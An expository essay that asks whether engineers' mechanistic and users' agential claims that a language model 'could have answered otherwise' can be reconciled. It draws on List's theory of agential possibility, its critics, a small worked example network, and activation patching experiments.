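# Can mechanistic and agential "could have" descriptions of neural network behaviour be combined?

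## What can it mean to say that a network could have answered otherwise?

A language model is a neural network that produces text through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on large amounts of writing. When a model gets a question wrong, people often say that it could have answered correctly. An engineer may mean that a different number at some point inside the network would have led to a different answer. A user may mean that the model, somewhat like a person, knew the answer or had a choice, and gave the wrong answer anyway. Philosophers use the same phrase in the debate on free will, where many hold that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise. Whether the engineer's and user's senses are compatible depends on exactly what each means, which is easier to work out once we understand how a model arrives at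 an answer.

### How a language model produces a token

A model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries long. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from an input to a score for every possible next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the steps with small numbers. The network turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers, which mix information from earlier positions into later ones. The numbers that arise along the way are the *activations*. From the list at the last position, v, the network computes a score for each vocabulary entry i:

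z_i = w_i · v + b_i

Here w_i is a list of learned numbers belonging to entry i, the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and b_i is a learned constant. The score z_i is the token's *logit*. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all entries j)

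Hydari and Iqbal's toy case is a customer-service program with four candidate tokens. "Look up the order" has a logit of 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

The program then has to pick one token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the one with the highest logit, here the order lookup. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program lays the four probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number from that interval, and outputs the token whose stretch contains the number. A draw of 0.70 lands just past the first stretch and produces an escalation. Before softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. The order lookup has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and only 0.453 at temperature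 2. By convention, "temperature 0" means greedy decoding. With either method, the program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, so one different token changes the input to every later step.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and produces the same draws in the same order whenever the seed is the same. Hydari and Iqbal therefore describe sampling in two ways. Before anyone sets the seed, the output is a sample from a distribution. Once the generator's state, the weights, the input, the decoding settings and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is a function of them. A system is *deterministic* if its complete state at one moment leaves only one thing that can happen next, and by that standard a language model with a known seed is deterministic even while it samples.

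### Why the same request can bring different answers

A user who sends the same request twice under greedy decoding should get the same text twice, but in practice often doesn't. The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 because of rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, the number format that networks run on, the order of additions can change a result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that this order varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, alters the order of additions within each request's own calculation. The unpredictable order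 in which parallel processing units finish is a common explanation, but it plays almost no part in the forward pass, since the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical bits every time. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". With rewritten routines whose order of additions does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

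Identical requests can also get different answers because many servers keep a prefix cache, a store of intermediate results for text already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) excluded the effects of batching by sending requests one at a time, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed, on eighty multi-step tasks in which a model called software tools. With no reuse of stored results, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten configurations. With reuse switched on, runs that used the cache diverged from runs that recomputed everything. For one model, this affected 37.4 per cent of tasks with weights stored at 16 bits and 82.5 per cent with weights compressed to four bits. Restoring the cache to its earlier state made each kind of run repeat exactly. The server was deterministic given its own state, but that state is not part of the request,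 and the user cannot see or control it.

Engineers can remove such variation, but doing so can slow serving. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, under the rewritten routines, a single request for reproducible output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests that this may be why reproducible runs are largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) guarantees reproducible output by controlling the shapes of the calculations instead, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than the rewritten routines allow. The irreproducibility of deployed models is therefore due more to serving costs than to the nature of neural networks, and it no more gives a model anything worth calling a choice than a coin toss would.

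Rounding differences affect what must count as the state of the system. A network's *microstate* is its full low-level state, which consists of its weights, input, activations and *sampling noise* (the random numbers used to sample the output). Two runs that round differently have different activations, so they are in different microstates even if the user typed the same words.

### Two descriptions of one system

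A *mechanistic description* accounts for behaviour in terms of weights, activations and the computations they carry out. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" in research on neural networks, two of which refer to a researcher's community. The narrowest use, which is the one that matters for "could have", requires a claim about causes inside the network. In their example, a model continues "ABABA" with "B" because one component finds an earlier "A" and another attends to what followed it. Such a description need not go down to individual numbers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that mechanisms contain other mechanisms and that no level of detail has a better claim than the others to be called mechanistic.

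An *agential description* explains behaviour in terms of beliefs, goals, options, abilities and choices. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that such explanations assume that the system has several options, evaluates them in the light of some goal, and picks one on that basis. Political scientists explain votes in this way, and economists explain purchases. Assuming several options creates a problem if the system is deterministic, because its microstate then allows only one outcome.

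Two terms from philosophy describe how a coarse description can relate to a fine one. One set of facts *supervenes* on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a neural network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts. List quotes the philosopher John Campbell making a similar claim about minds and bodies. This dependence runs only one way. A higher-level state is *multiply realisable* if many different lower-level states can produce it, as many arrangements of molecules can produce one temperature. Something similar is true of networks. Williams and colleagues note that many different algorithms can solve the same task, so we cannot tell which one a network runs just from its success at the task.

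### A network small enough to check by hand

Real models have billions of weights, but the following *example network* is small enough to check completely on paper. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two possible outputs, A and B.

- Hidden units: h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2), where ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0.
- Logits: zA = 2·h1 and zB = h1 + h2.

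| Input (x1, x2) | h1, h2 | zA, zB | Greedy output | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | A | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | B | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | A | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two candidates, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, and here zA − zB = h1 − h2. The greedy output is A when h1 is larger and B when h2 is larger. On the input (1, 1), a rounding error in the last digit would be enough to determine the output. Heavy server load can change a real model's output in the same way when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

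The table contains examples of both multiple realisability and supervenience. The coarse state "A leads by 1" is multiply realisable because both (1, 0) and (2, 1) produce it. It also supervenes on the hidden units, which means the lead cannot change unless h1 or h2 changes. A second network, the *twin network* used below, has zA = h1 and zB = h2. It gives the same probabilities as the example network on every input but computes its logits differently.

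The example network serves to distinguish several similarly worded claims, and should not be mistaken for an agent. List would not call it one. He does not count even a thermostat or a chess computer as an agent because, he argues, we can explain what they do perfectly well without mentioning choice.

### Six readings of "it could have output B"

Suppose the example network receives (1, 0), decodes greedily and outputs A, and somebody remarks that it could have output B.

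On the strictest reading, the remark means that B was *possible given the microstate*, so the network might still have produced B with exactly the same weights, input, activations and any random draw. For a deterministic network, this is false whenever the output was in fact A. It is also false when the output is sampled, because the draw is part of the microstate. If A occupies the interval from 0 to 0.731 and the draw is 0.42, the output must be A.

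"The network could have answered B" can mean that B was *possible under sampling*, with everything except the random draw held fixed. B had a probability of 0.269 under sampling, but was not possible under greedy decoding. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so this reading counts even absurd tokens as possible unless the program discards unlikely ones before drawing, as some common sampling methods do.

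A record can also leave out part of the microstate. If it includes only that x1 was 1, both (1, 0) and (1, 2) fit it. These lead to different outputs, so B was *possible given a coarser state* even though nothing in the network is random. The prompt about Feynman is a coarser state in the same sense, because it is compatible with runs that output "Queens" and runs that do not. List holds that the possibilities relevant to choice are also relative to a coarse state, that of the agent rather than of its hardware.

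An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. If we keep the input at (1, 0) and set h2 to 2, the logits become 2 and 3 and the network outputs B, so B *would follow an intervention*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out the theory of causation behind this test, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all else stays fixed. By that standard, h2 is a direct cause of zB and affects the answer through it. But without intervention the network never has h2 = 2 when x2 = 0, so the test shows how the parts depend on one another but not whether the network could have reached that state by itself.

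When people say a network could have answered otherwise, they often mean that the other answer is within its abilities. The network outputs B whenever h2 exceeds h1, as on (1, 2), so B is in its repertoire even when it outputs A. Millière and Buckner connect this with the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. A speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the language, and a language model may likewise make some errors without lacking the competence. It is less obvious what the repertoire implies about (1, 0), an input on which greedy decoding always gives A.

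The remaining reading is that the network *represented B as a candidate*. In a weak sense this is trivially true, because the network computed a logit of 1 for B, just as a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In a stronger sense, it means that something inside the network stands for B as a possible answer and helps produce the output. A chess program that lists the legal moves and scores each one comes close to representing candidates in this stronger sense. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a standard forward pass does not search or branch internally. A score in the final layer is therefore poor evidence that the network weighed alternatives beforehand. The hidden units of the example network don't contain anything that stands for B either, since h1 feeds both logits and h2 passes on the second input when it is positive.

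### What "combined" may mean

Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the network could have output B. Some of these disagreements vanish once each person says which reading they meant. The two descriptions are then combined, but only in the weakest sense, that they *do not contradict each other*. "The microstate left only A" and "B was possible given that x1 was 1" are compatible in this way because they describe what was possible relative to different states. But compatibility is easy to achieve, since the claim that the network enjoys outputting A does not contradict anything in the table either.

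A stronger requirement is that *the mechanistic facts settle the agential claim*, so that no two cases with the same mechanism could differ in whether the claim is true. This is supervenience applied to a single sentence. "The network is able to output B" meets the requirement if being able means only that some input leads to B, since the weights determine that. "The network could have given the right answer" may not meet it, because what makes B right may lie outside the network, in the meaning of the question or the state of the world. The weights and activations then settle the claim only together with facts about the surroundings. The facts can also settle a claim without anyone knowing whether it is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the strange paradox of their field that researchers have complete knowledge of a network's low-level facts, can intervene at any point with arbitrary precision,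 and still do not understand the system.

The most demanding standard is that the two descriptions agree on what would happen under matching interventions. A simpler causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one if changing corresponding variables in both gives the same results. Saphra and Wiegreffe present this relation as the reason a high-level account can be a faithful simplification of a network. A simple account of the example network is that A and B each have some support, and the answer with more support wins. In the network, h1 corresponds to the support for A and h2 to the support for B. On the input (1, 0), raising the support for B to 2 makes B win in the simple account, and setting h2 to 2 makes the network output B. The two descriptions also agree for any other pair of values.

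Agreement on ordinary inputs would not have been enough. The twin network matches the example network on every input, but if we set the logit for A to 0.5 in both networks on input (1, 0), their outputs differ. The example network outputs B because its logit for B is 1, while the twin outputs A because its logit for B is 0. Somebody who explained the example network by the twin's structure would predict every answer correctly but would be wrong about what the example network would have output if its logit for A had been lower.

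## Does a deterministic computation leave more than one output possible?

On the input (1, 0) with greedy decoding, the microstate of the example network leaves only A possible. Human brains may be deterministic too, and many philosophers have concluded that, if they are, nobody could ever have done otherwise. List's *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011, final version 2014) is the most detailed attempt to resist this conclusion without weakening the meaning of "could have". The paper is about people, but its formal part applies to anything that has both a fine and a coarse description, including a network.

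### The missing step in the argument from determinism

List starts from a standard argument that free will and determinism are incompatible. Free will requires that more than one course of action is possible for the agent at the time of the choice, but determinism implies that only one is, so nobody in a deterministic world has free will. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement of alternatives. Others weaken it, for instance by requiring only that the agent would have done otherwise if she had tried. List keeps the requirement unconditional and instead disputes the claim that determinism leaves only one course of action possible.

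Determinism only concerns what can follow from the complete physical state of the world. To draw a conclusion about agents, we need a further premise, which List calls the *linking assumption*: if only one future sequence of events is physically possible, then only one course of action is possible for the agent. He rejects it because he thinks physical possibility is relative to the full physical state, whereas what is possible for an agent, which he calls *agential possibility*, is relative to her *agential state*. This is the coarser state of the agent and her surroundings that psychology or decision theory would describe.

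Ordinary speech gives List some support. The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in the 1970s that "can" always comes with an "in view of" phrase, which speakers often leave out. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but cannot in view of the ticket price. In one of her examples, a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher objects that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation, including all his dispositions, the murderer could only have done what he did. Kratzer thinks the philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who had only certain aspects of the situation in mind. List adds that the relevant aspects are the ones our best account of agents would mention.

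### How histories can branch above but not below

The formal model needs only a few definitions. A system has a set of possible states, S. A *history* h assigns a state h(t) to each moment t, and the laws allow some histories and exclude others. A system is deterministic if any two allowed histories that agree up to some moment agree completely:

if h and h′ agree up to t, then h = h′

At time t, a history h′ is *accessible* from h if the two agree up to t. Something is possible at t if it happens in at least one accessible history. In a deterministic system, the only history accessible from h is h itself, so only what happens in h is possible.

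List then adds a mapping, σ, from each physical state s to an agential state σ(s). Each physical state determines exactly one agential state (supervenience), but several physical states may determine the same one (multiple realisability). Applying σ at every moment turns a physical history into an agential history. The definitions of accessibility and possibility stay the same, so an action is agentially possible at t if the agent performs it in some agential history that matches the actual one up to t.

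Two physical histories that differ from the start can have the same agential states up to t and different ones afterwards. The agential histories branch at t, although no physical history does. The example network has such a branch if our coarse description records only the first input, the first hidden unit and the output.

| History | Input | Hidden units | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, first run | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | A |
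| Full, second run | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | B |
| Coarse, first run | x1 = 1 | h1 = 1 | A |
| Coarse, second run | x1 = 1 | h1 = 1 | B |

The full histories differ at every moment, but the coarse histories are the same until the output. So on the input (1, 0), B was possible relative to the coarse state.

Branching also depends on which histories we allow. Of the four inputs in the network's table, only (2, 1) has x1 = 2, so x1 = 2 leaves only A possible. If we add the input (2, 3), which gives logits of 4 and 5, B also becomes possible when x1 = 2, even though the weights haven't changed.

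List's critics mostly accept that determinism at a lower level is consistent with branching at a higher one, and List notes that the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield independently reached a similar result. But the critics deny that the kind of possibility List defines is the one that matters when we ask whether somebody could have done otherwise. List thinks it is, because he holds that the sciences of human behaviour cannot do without options and that we should take what our best theories need at face value. He says that discovering a deterministic psychology, in which a person's agential state alone left her a single course of action, would prove him wrong, as would a physics so complete that we stopped using psychological descriptions altogether.

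### Does the branching only express ignorance?

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, built a probabilistic model from List's assumptions to show that the branching is an illusion. The model has three physical states, each with exactly one successor, and two agential states. The example network reproduces this structure if three inputs occur with the probabilities Gebharter gives the physical states.

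| Input | Probability | Coarse state | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.2 | x1 = 2 | A |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | x1 = 1 | A |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | x1 = 1 | B |

The coarse state x1 = 1 has a total probability of 0.8. It leads to A with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and to B with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. List obtains the same figures for his agent's two possible futures. So far the model seems to support his view, since every physical transition has a probability of 1 and the agential ones do not.

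Gebharter then questions the basis for the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A deterministic world starts in one physical state, so one of these probabilities should be 1 and the others 0. Whichever it is, only one agential history remains. Intermediate values would make sense only as a measure of someone's ignorance of the physical state. He concludes that the model could explain why an agent *feels* free in a deterministic world, but leaves her no real alternative.

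List's definitions suggest a reply. Under determinism, each state fixes what follows, and the transitions in Gebharter's model already express that completely. Setting one starting probability to 1 adds the actual starting state to what we hold fixed. Both philosophers agree that nothing else is possible relative to that state. Supervenience then guarantees that the agent *will* do one particular thing, but we still need the disputed linking assumption to conclude that this was the only thing possible *for her*.

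The intermediate probabilities can be frequencies rather than measures of ignorance. Suppose a server's log shows that 30 per cent of requests are (1, 0) and 50 per cent are (1, 2). Then 37.5 per cent of the requests with x1 = 1 receive A, even if an engineer knows x2 for every request. List points to statistical mechanics, which assigns probabilities to the coarse states of a gas whose particles move deterministically, and some philosophers regard those probabilities as objective. But the 37.5 per cent figure describes a class of requests, so Gebharter could still ask why a fact about other requests should make it true that a particular request that received A could have ended in B.

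Near the end of his paper, List considers the objection that he secures free will only by defining it relative to what the special sciences happen not to know. He answers that beliefs and desires also appear only at the higher level, and that few people doubt they are real for that reason. The comparison is less helpful than he suggests. Learning every detail of someone's brain would give us no reason to take back the claim that she believes it is raining, but learning that x2 was 0 does give us some reason to take back the claim that this run could have ended in B.

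### Cases in which we know the physical details

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, illustrates this worry with a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. The machine is deterministic, but minute differences between firings send some atoms through and others into the surface. When a particular firing ends in red, List's definition implies that the green light could have come on, because some firings with the same visible history end in green. This seems wrong to Wright about that particular atom, because physical causes had already put it on a path through the slit, and that path determined which light came on.

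In another version, a detector measures each atom's velocity just after release, and scientists have learned from many earlier firings which readings lead to which light. Once the detector shows that an atom will go through, it seems pointless to insist that the green light can still come on this time. We can only make the harmless general remark that it sometimes comes on.

The version with the detector is less of a problem for List. An instrument reading is a macroscopic fact, and his agential states include the macroscopic surroundings. When the reading appears, the coarse state becomes finer and excludes the firings that end in green, just as B is excluded if the network's log starts to record x2. His model therefore predicts the change in our verdict. Without a detector, the visible history is compatible with either light, so he has to say that this particular firing could have ended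 in green. He might answer that a slit machine makes no choices, so no theory of agency gives us a reason to describe it coarsely. But then branching contributes very little to his account, because the machine's histories branch as much as an agent's.

Wright wants to extend the verdict from atoms to people. In Wright's example, you are in London on Friday, wondering whether to visit a friend in Manchester on Saturday. Wright argues that if determinism is true and you stay in London, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere else on Saturday. So your body could not have been in Manchester, and neither could you. List would object to the step from the atoms to the body, which applies the linking assumption to location. Wright concedes that this step would beg the question without independent support, and offers the slit machine as that support. The case for extending the verdict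 to people therefore depends on how much weight we give to our reaction to the single atom.

Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, draws a more modest conclusion from a similar case. Afia wants a drink of water. Two physical states could realise this desire, one of which leads her to get up and the other to stay where she is. We later learn that she got up, so we can work out which state she was in. Menges thinks that in one everyday sense she could not have stayed, and that physical determinism explains why, but he does not claim that this is the only sense. If Afia becomes a physicist, the question whether she could have become a lawyer may be about her talents, about whether a legal career was consistent with her earlier state of mind, or about whether any course of events open to her led there. He finds the question about talents the most natural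 and sees no reason to prefer either of the other two.

List can accept all of this. On Kratzer's account of "can", the same sentence may be true given one set of facts and false given another, so List can grant a link between physics and action in one sense of "can" while denying it in his own. He still has to show that his sense is the one that matters for free will, and another of Menges's cases makes that difficult.

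In one example, Charlie and Dadi each kill Afia out of the same envy and after the same doubts. Charlie's state of mind could have been physically realised in a second way, which would have led him to spare her, whereas Dadi's had only one possible realisation. By List's definition, only Charlie could have done otherwise. Menges finds it implausible that this difference makes Charlie a fair target of blame but not Dadi, since the same things went on in their minds.

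We can build the same contrast from two copies of the example network. One copy receives both (1, 0) and (1, 2), while the other never receives any input with x1 = 1 except (1, 0). Both do identical arithmetic on (1, 0) and output A. Relative to the state x1 = 1, only the first copy could have output B, and this difference comes entirely from inputs that neither copy was processing at the time.

List's texts commit him to accepting the verdict on Dadi. He says that determinism at the psychological level would threaten free will, and that courts already treat people as less responsible if their psychology left them only one course of action. But courts usually have compulsion in mind, whereas Dadi hesitates and decides just as Charlie does. Wright reports that List answered a related worry in correspondence by saying that responsibility, like agency, belongs to the agential level, so we should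 look for its conditions there. That doesn't help with Dadi, whose actual thoughts and desires match Charlie's at that level too. In his later paper on AI, List separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought. But he still treats free will as necessary for responsibility, so Dadi is still excused.

### Possibility without the agential level

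The idea that "could have" depends on context, which Knowles (2025) defends in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, may survive even if List's choice of level does not. Knowles says the argument from determinism uses "all-in possibility", which holds fixed all the laws of nature and every detail of some past state of the world. Incompatibilists often describe this as the real or categorical kind of possibility. He replies that holding more facts fixed only narrows what is possible toward what actually happens. If we held every fact fixed, including those about the future, nothing else would be possible, whether or not determinism is true. Similarly, in Gebharter's model and the slit machine, adding the exact starting state or the path of the atom narrows the question, and we need a further argument to show that the narrower question is the one that matters.

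Knowles thinks that the relevant possibility must take account of the agent's actual situation, so we should include all of it by default and need a reason to leave anything out. Not knowing the facts in question is not a good enough reason: "Freedom is not contingent on ignorance." He objects to List's proposal on these grounds, because it holds fixed all the macroscopic facts and nothing else, and he sees no good reason either to include all of those facts or to exclude the rest.

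Knowles argues that we shouldn't hold fixed *only* macroscopic facts. He describes a man with two pieces of shiny metal, one of which is gold. Which piece the man can bend with his teeth depends on the metal's microscopic properties, and it would be odd to ignore them. Knowles also argues that we shouldn't hold fixed *all* macroscopic facts. In his example, Freddy is about to buy an ice cream. To predict what Freddy will buy, we first list the flavours the van sells and then use his tastes to work out which one he will pick, so his tastes play no part in settling what the options are. If we hold his tastes fixed from the start, as List does, the better we understand Freddy, the fewer options he seems to have.

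The gold is a minor difficulty, since softness is a macroscopic property and List can include it in the agent's surroundings. He would reply to the case of Freddy that what is possible for an agent differs from what is rational for her. Martin Luther said he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church, but he could in fact have renounced it. Both courses were possible for him, though his convictions made only one rational. Knowles foresees this reply and answers that a theory of behaviour that left only one course open would predict even better. On List's view, the discovery that behaviour follows deterministic laws would be a disaster for the behavioural sciences, but Knowles expects that behavioural scientists would simply try to find out what the laws were.

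Knowles's own proposal is *gap-agential* possibility. We hold fixed everything about the agent's circumstances, down to the microscopic details, but leave out her will, meaning her desires, values and aims. If somebody could have acted otherwise in exactly those circumstances, then so could she. Knowles supports this with the way excuses work. "I had no alternative" excuses a person because even a saint would have done the same in her position, so the act reveals nothing about her, but it is no excuse to say "Anyone exactly like me would have done the same". The proposal also treats Charlie and Dadi alike, since a man with better values would have spared Afia in either one's circumstances. Its weak point is deciding what counts as part of the will. An addict's craving seems to limit her freedom from within, and Knowles suggests counting such cravings as external when they override her normal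 way of deciding, but he admits that he has no general account of what is external to the will.

### What can a language model's agential state leave out?

In his paper on AI, List applies his argument to computers. A micro-level description covers vast numbers of binary operations in logic gates, and what is possible is relative to the system's microstate. A macro-level description covers cognition and agency, and what is possible is relative to the system's macrostate. Since the macrostate is coarser, there may be alternatives at the macro-level even when there are none at the micro-level. According to List, if a system is best explained as an agent that chooses between options, the underlying deterministic processes are irrelevant. He concludes only that there may be alternatives. Whether there are any depends on which variables make up the macrostate, and he does not specify these for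 a language model.

A model's weights, its prompt, the sampling noise and the exact way the hardware rounds together determine a single output. An agential state that leaves two outputs possible must therefore be coarser about at least one of them. Describing only the activations more coarsely does not leave a second output possible, because the network computes them from the weights and the prompt, and they cannot vary while everything else stays the same. When we describe a person by her beliefs and surroundings, we leave out an enormous amount of detail about her brain, and this detail can differ from one occasion to the next. A language model has much less hidden detail to create branching, because a deployed model usually has the same weights in every run and anyone with access can read its prompt.

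If we don't hold the sampling noise fixed, Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service program could have denied the request instead of looking up the order. With greedy decoding, it could only have looked up the order. An operator could therefore give a model alternatives or remove them by changing one decoding setting, without changing anything the model had learned. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, gives a separate reason to reject this as a basis for choice. Discussing quantum randomness in the brain, he argues that agency requires forks in the road among which the agent can choose, and that the different outcomes of a random process are not such forks. His argument seems to apply equally to a pseudo-random draw on a server.

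Leaving out the rounding has even stranger results. In the experiment with the prompt about Richard Feynman, the weights and the prompt allowed both "Queens" and "New York City" as continuations. This case meets List's formal definition, although it involves nothing worth calling a choice.

Describing the prompt coarsely is more promising. Suppose a model, under greedy decoding, answers "Canberra" to one way of asking for the capital of Australia and "Sydney" to another. The state "somebody asked for the capital of Australia" leaves both answers possible. This is close to what List has in mind, since an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals would include what the user wanted to know but seldom the exact wording. But the wording of a question is clearly a macroscopic fact about the model's surroundings. If it reliably changes the answers, a good theory of the model's behaviour will take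 it into account, and the state will become finer. The case of Freddy applies here with more force, because under greedy decoding the exact prompt and the weights together predict the answer almost perfectly.

We might also leave the weights unspecified and describe the model only by the beliefs and goals they produce. Many sets of weights could presumably produce the same beliefs and goals, and some of those sets might give a different answer. They are the closest parallel to the many brain states that can realise one human desire. But a person's own brain might have been in any of those states, whereas other weights belong to other models, or to earlier or later versions of this one. "It could have answered differently" would therefore mean that a very similar model would have answered differently.

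Knowles's proposal also varies the weights, but has a reason for doing so. Applied to a network, it would hold fixed the exact input and the decoding settings and vary only what corresponds to the will. In the example network on the input (1, 0), we might treat the 2 in zA = 2·h1 as a preference for A. If we lower it to 0.5, the logits become 0.5 and 1, and the network outputs B. In that sense B was possible on this very input. But nothing in the arithmetic marks the 2 as a preference. It could as well represent an ability to recognise A, and the proposal holds abilities fixed. The proposal sets no clear boundary around the will. This is an unresolved detail when it is applied to people, but it leaves the proposal without a definite result for networks.

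### Would any function pass?

The formal definition of agential possibility is easy to satisfy. If we describe the runs of a function f(a, b) by a alone, more than one output is possible relative to a when f gives different results for different values of b that we count as possible. Suppose a pocket calculator's log keeps only the first number of each sum, and the calculator has just added 2 and 2. Relative to the log, it could have displayed 5, because somebody might have entered 2 and 3. If the description is coarse enough, every output that a system ever produces counts as possible on every occasion. In the example network, the description "the network received some input" makes B possible in every run.

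The definition doesn't count every system as branching. If we cut the connection from h2 to zB, the logits become 2·h1 and h1, and the network outputs A on every input with x1 = 1. Leaving x2 out of the description then leaves only one output possible, because the output no longer depends on x2. So when a system branches at the coarse level, its output really does depend on something the description omits. This is true of calculators, thermostats and slot machines as well as people.

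List recognises that the mapping must do more than lose information. His result holds only "given a suitable many-to-one supervenience mapping", and he relies on the best theory of the agent to supply one. He also relies on that theory to avoid attributing free will to a chess computer. He mentions a further restriction, which he credits to the philosopher David Storrs-Fox but sets aside for simplicity. Under this restriction, an agent can do something only if it is agentially possible and she would succeed if she tried. That would rule out outcomes she has no control over, such as the Feynman answers that varied with the load on the server. It would also require us to say what counts as trying for a language model.

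The appeal to the best theory gives us a reason to speak of options, but it does not clearly give us branching. Suppose we explain the customer-service program's behaviour by saying that it looked up the order because this served the customer better than escalating, asking for clarification or denying the request. The explanation needs all four options, because it compares the lookup with the other three. It does not need each option to be consistent with everything we know about the program and the request at the macro-level. If the macrostate included the weights and the exact wording of the request, only one option would be possible under greedy decoding, but the explanation would be just as good. The program would still have four options in the sense that the explanation requires.

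## What do changes to a network's internals show about what it could have output?

Engineers who say that a model could have answered differently are often thinking of an experiment in which they changed an activation while the model was running and the answer changed. Such an experiment supports a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. It does not by itself show that the network could have given the other answer without that change.

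### Patching and ablation

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with subject-verb agreement. After "The manager", a competent language model gives "is" a higher logit than "are", and after "The managers" it does the reverse. To test whether a hidden unit helps the model get the verb right, a researcher runs the model on "The managers" and records the unit's activation. She then runs it on "The manager" and subtracts the logit of "are" from the logit of "is". She runs "The manager" again, but overwrites the unit's activation with the recorded one and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the difference between the logits shrinks or becomes negative, the unit affects the choice of verb on this input.

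The size of the change is the unit's *indirect effect*, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is the quantity the researcher measures, x is the input, z₁ is the unit's own activation on x, z₂ is the activation that replaces it, and "do" marks an intervention. In the example network, let m be A's lead over B, which is 1 on the input (1, 0). Replacing h2 with its value from the run on (1, 2) sets it to 2, which we saw makes the network output B. A's lead becomes −1, so the indirect effect is 1 − (−1) = 2.

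*Ablation* removes a unit's normal contribution by replacing its activation with 0, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on an unrelated input. On (1, 2), the example network outputs B. Setting h2 to 0 makes the logits 2 and 1, so the network outputs A. Setting h2 to 1, its average over the four inputs in the network's table, makes the logits tie. Whether the network would have output B without h2 therefore depends on the replacement value.

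The effect of a copied activation also depends on the rest of the run. If we copy h2 = 2 into a run on (3, 0), the logits are 6 and 5, and the output stays A. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* therefore recommends testing a proposed circuit, a part of the network that is thought to produce a behaviour, in both directions. Copying the circuit's normal activations into an altered run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, and copying altered activations into a normal run tests whether the behaviour breaks down. In the post's toy network, several rival circuits passed both tests perfectly. One did better than the others only when the experimenters swapped everything outside the circuit.

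### From "would have" to "could have"

The experiment on (1, 0) shows that if h2 had been 2, and the rest of the network had computed as usual, the output would have been B. Whether h2 could have been 2 is a separate question, which the experiment does not settle. Similarly, "If she had been in Berlin, she would have been in Germany" is true of somebody locked in a cell in Paris, whether or not she could have got to Berlin. To conclude that B was possible, we also need the premise that the conditional's "if" part was possible.

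That premise is false if we hold the microstate fixed, because h2 is then 0. An engineer who overwrites h2 adds an outside cause that the original run did not have.

We could make the premise true by allowing the input to vary, since (1, 2) produces h2 = 2 without a patch. But then we could just run the network on (1, 2). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If a patch replaces everything through which the input can affect the output, the network outputs exactly what it would on the input that the patched values came from. For two prompts of equal length, replacing the activations at every position of one layer is enough. We learn something new from a patch only when it replaces *part* of the state, because we can then see which part makes the difference.

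### Causes that single changes miss

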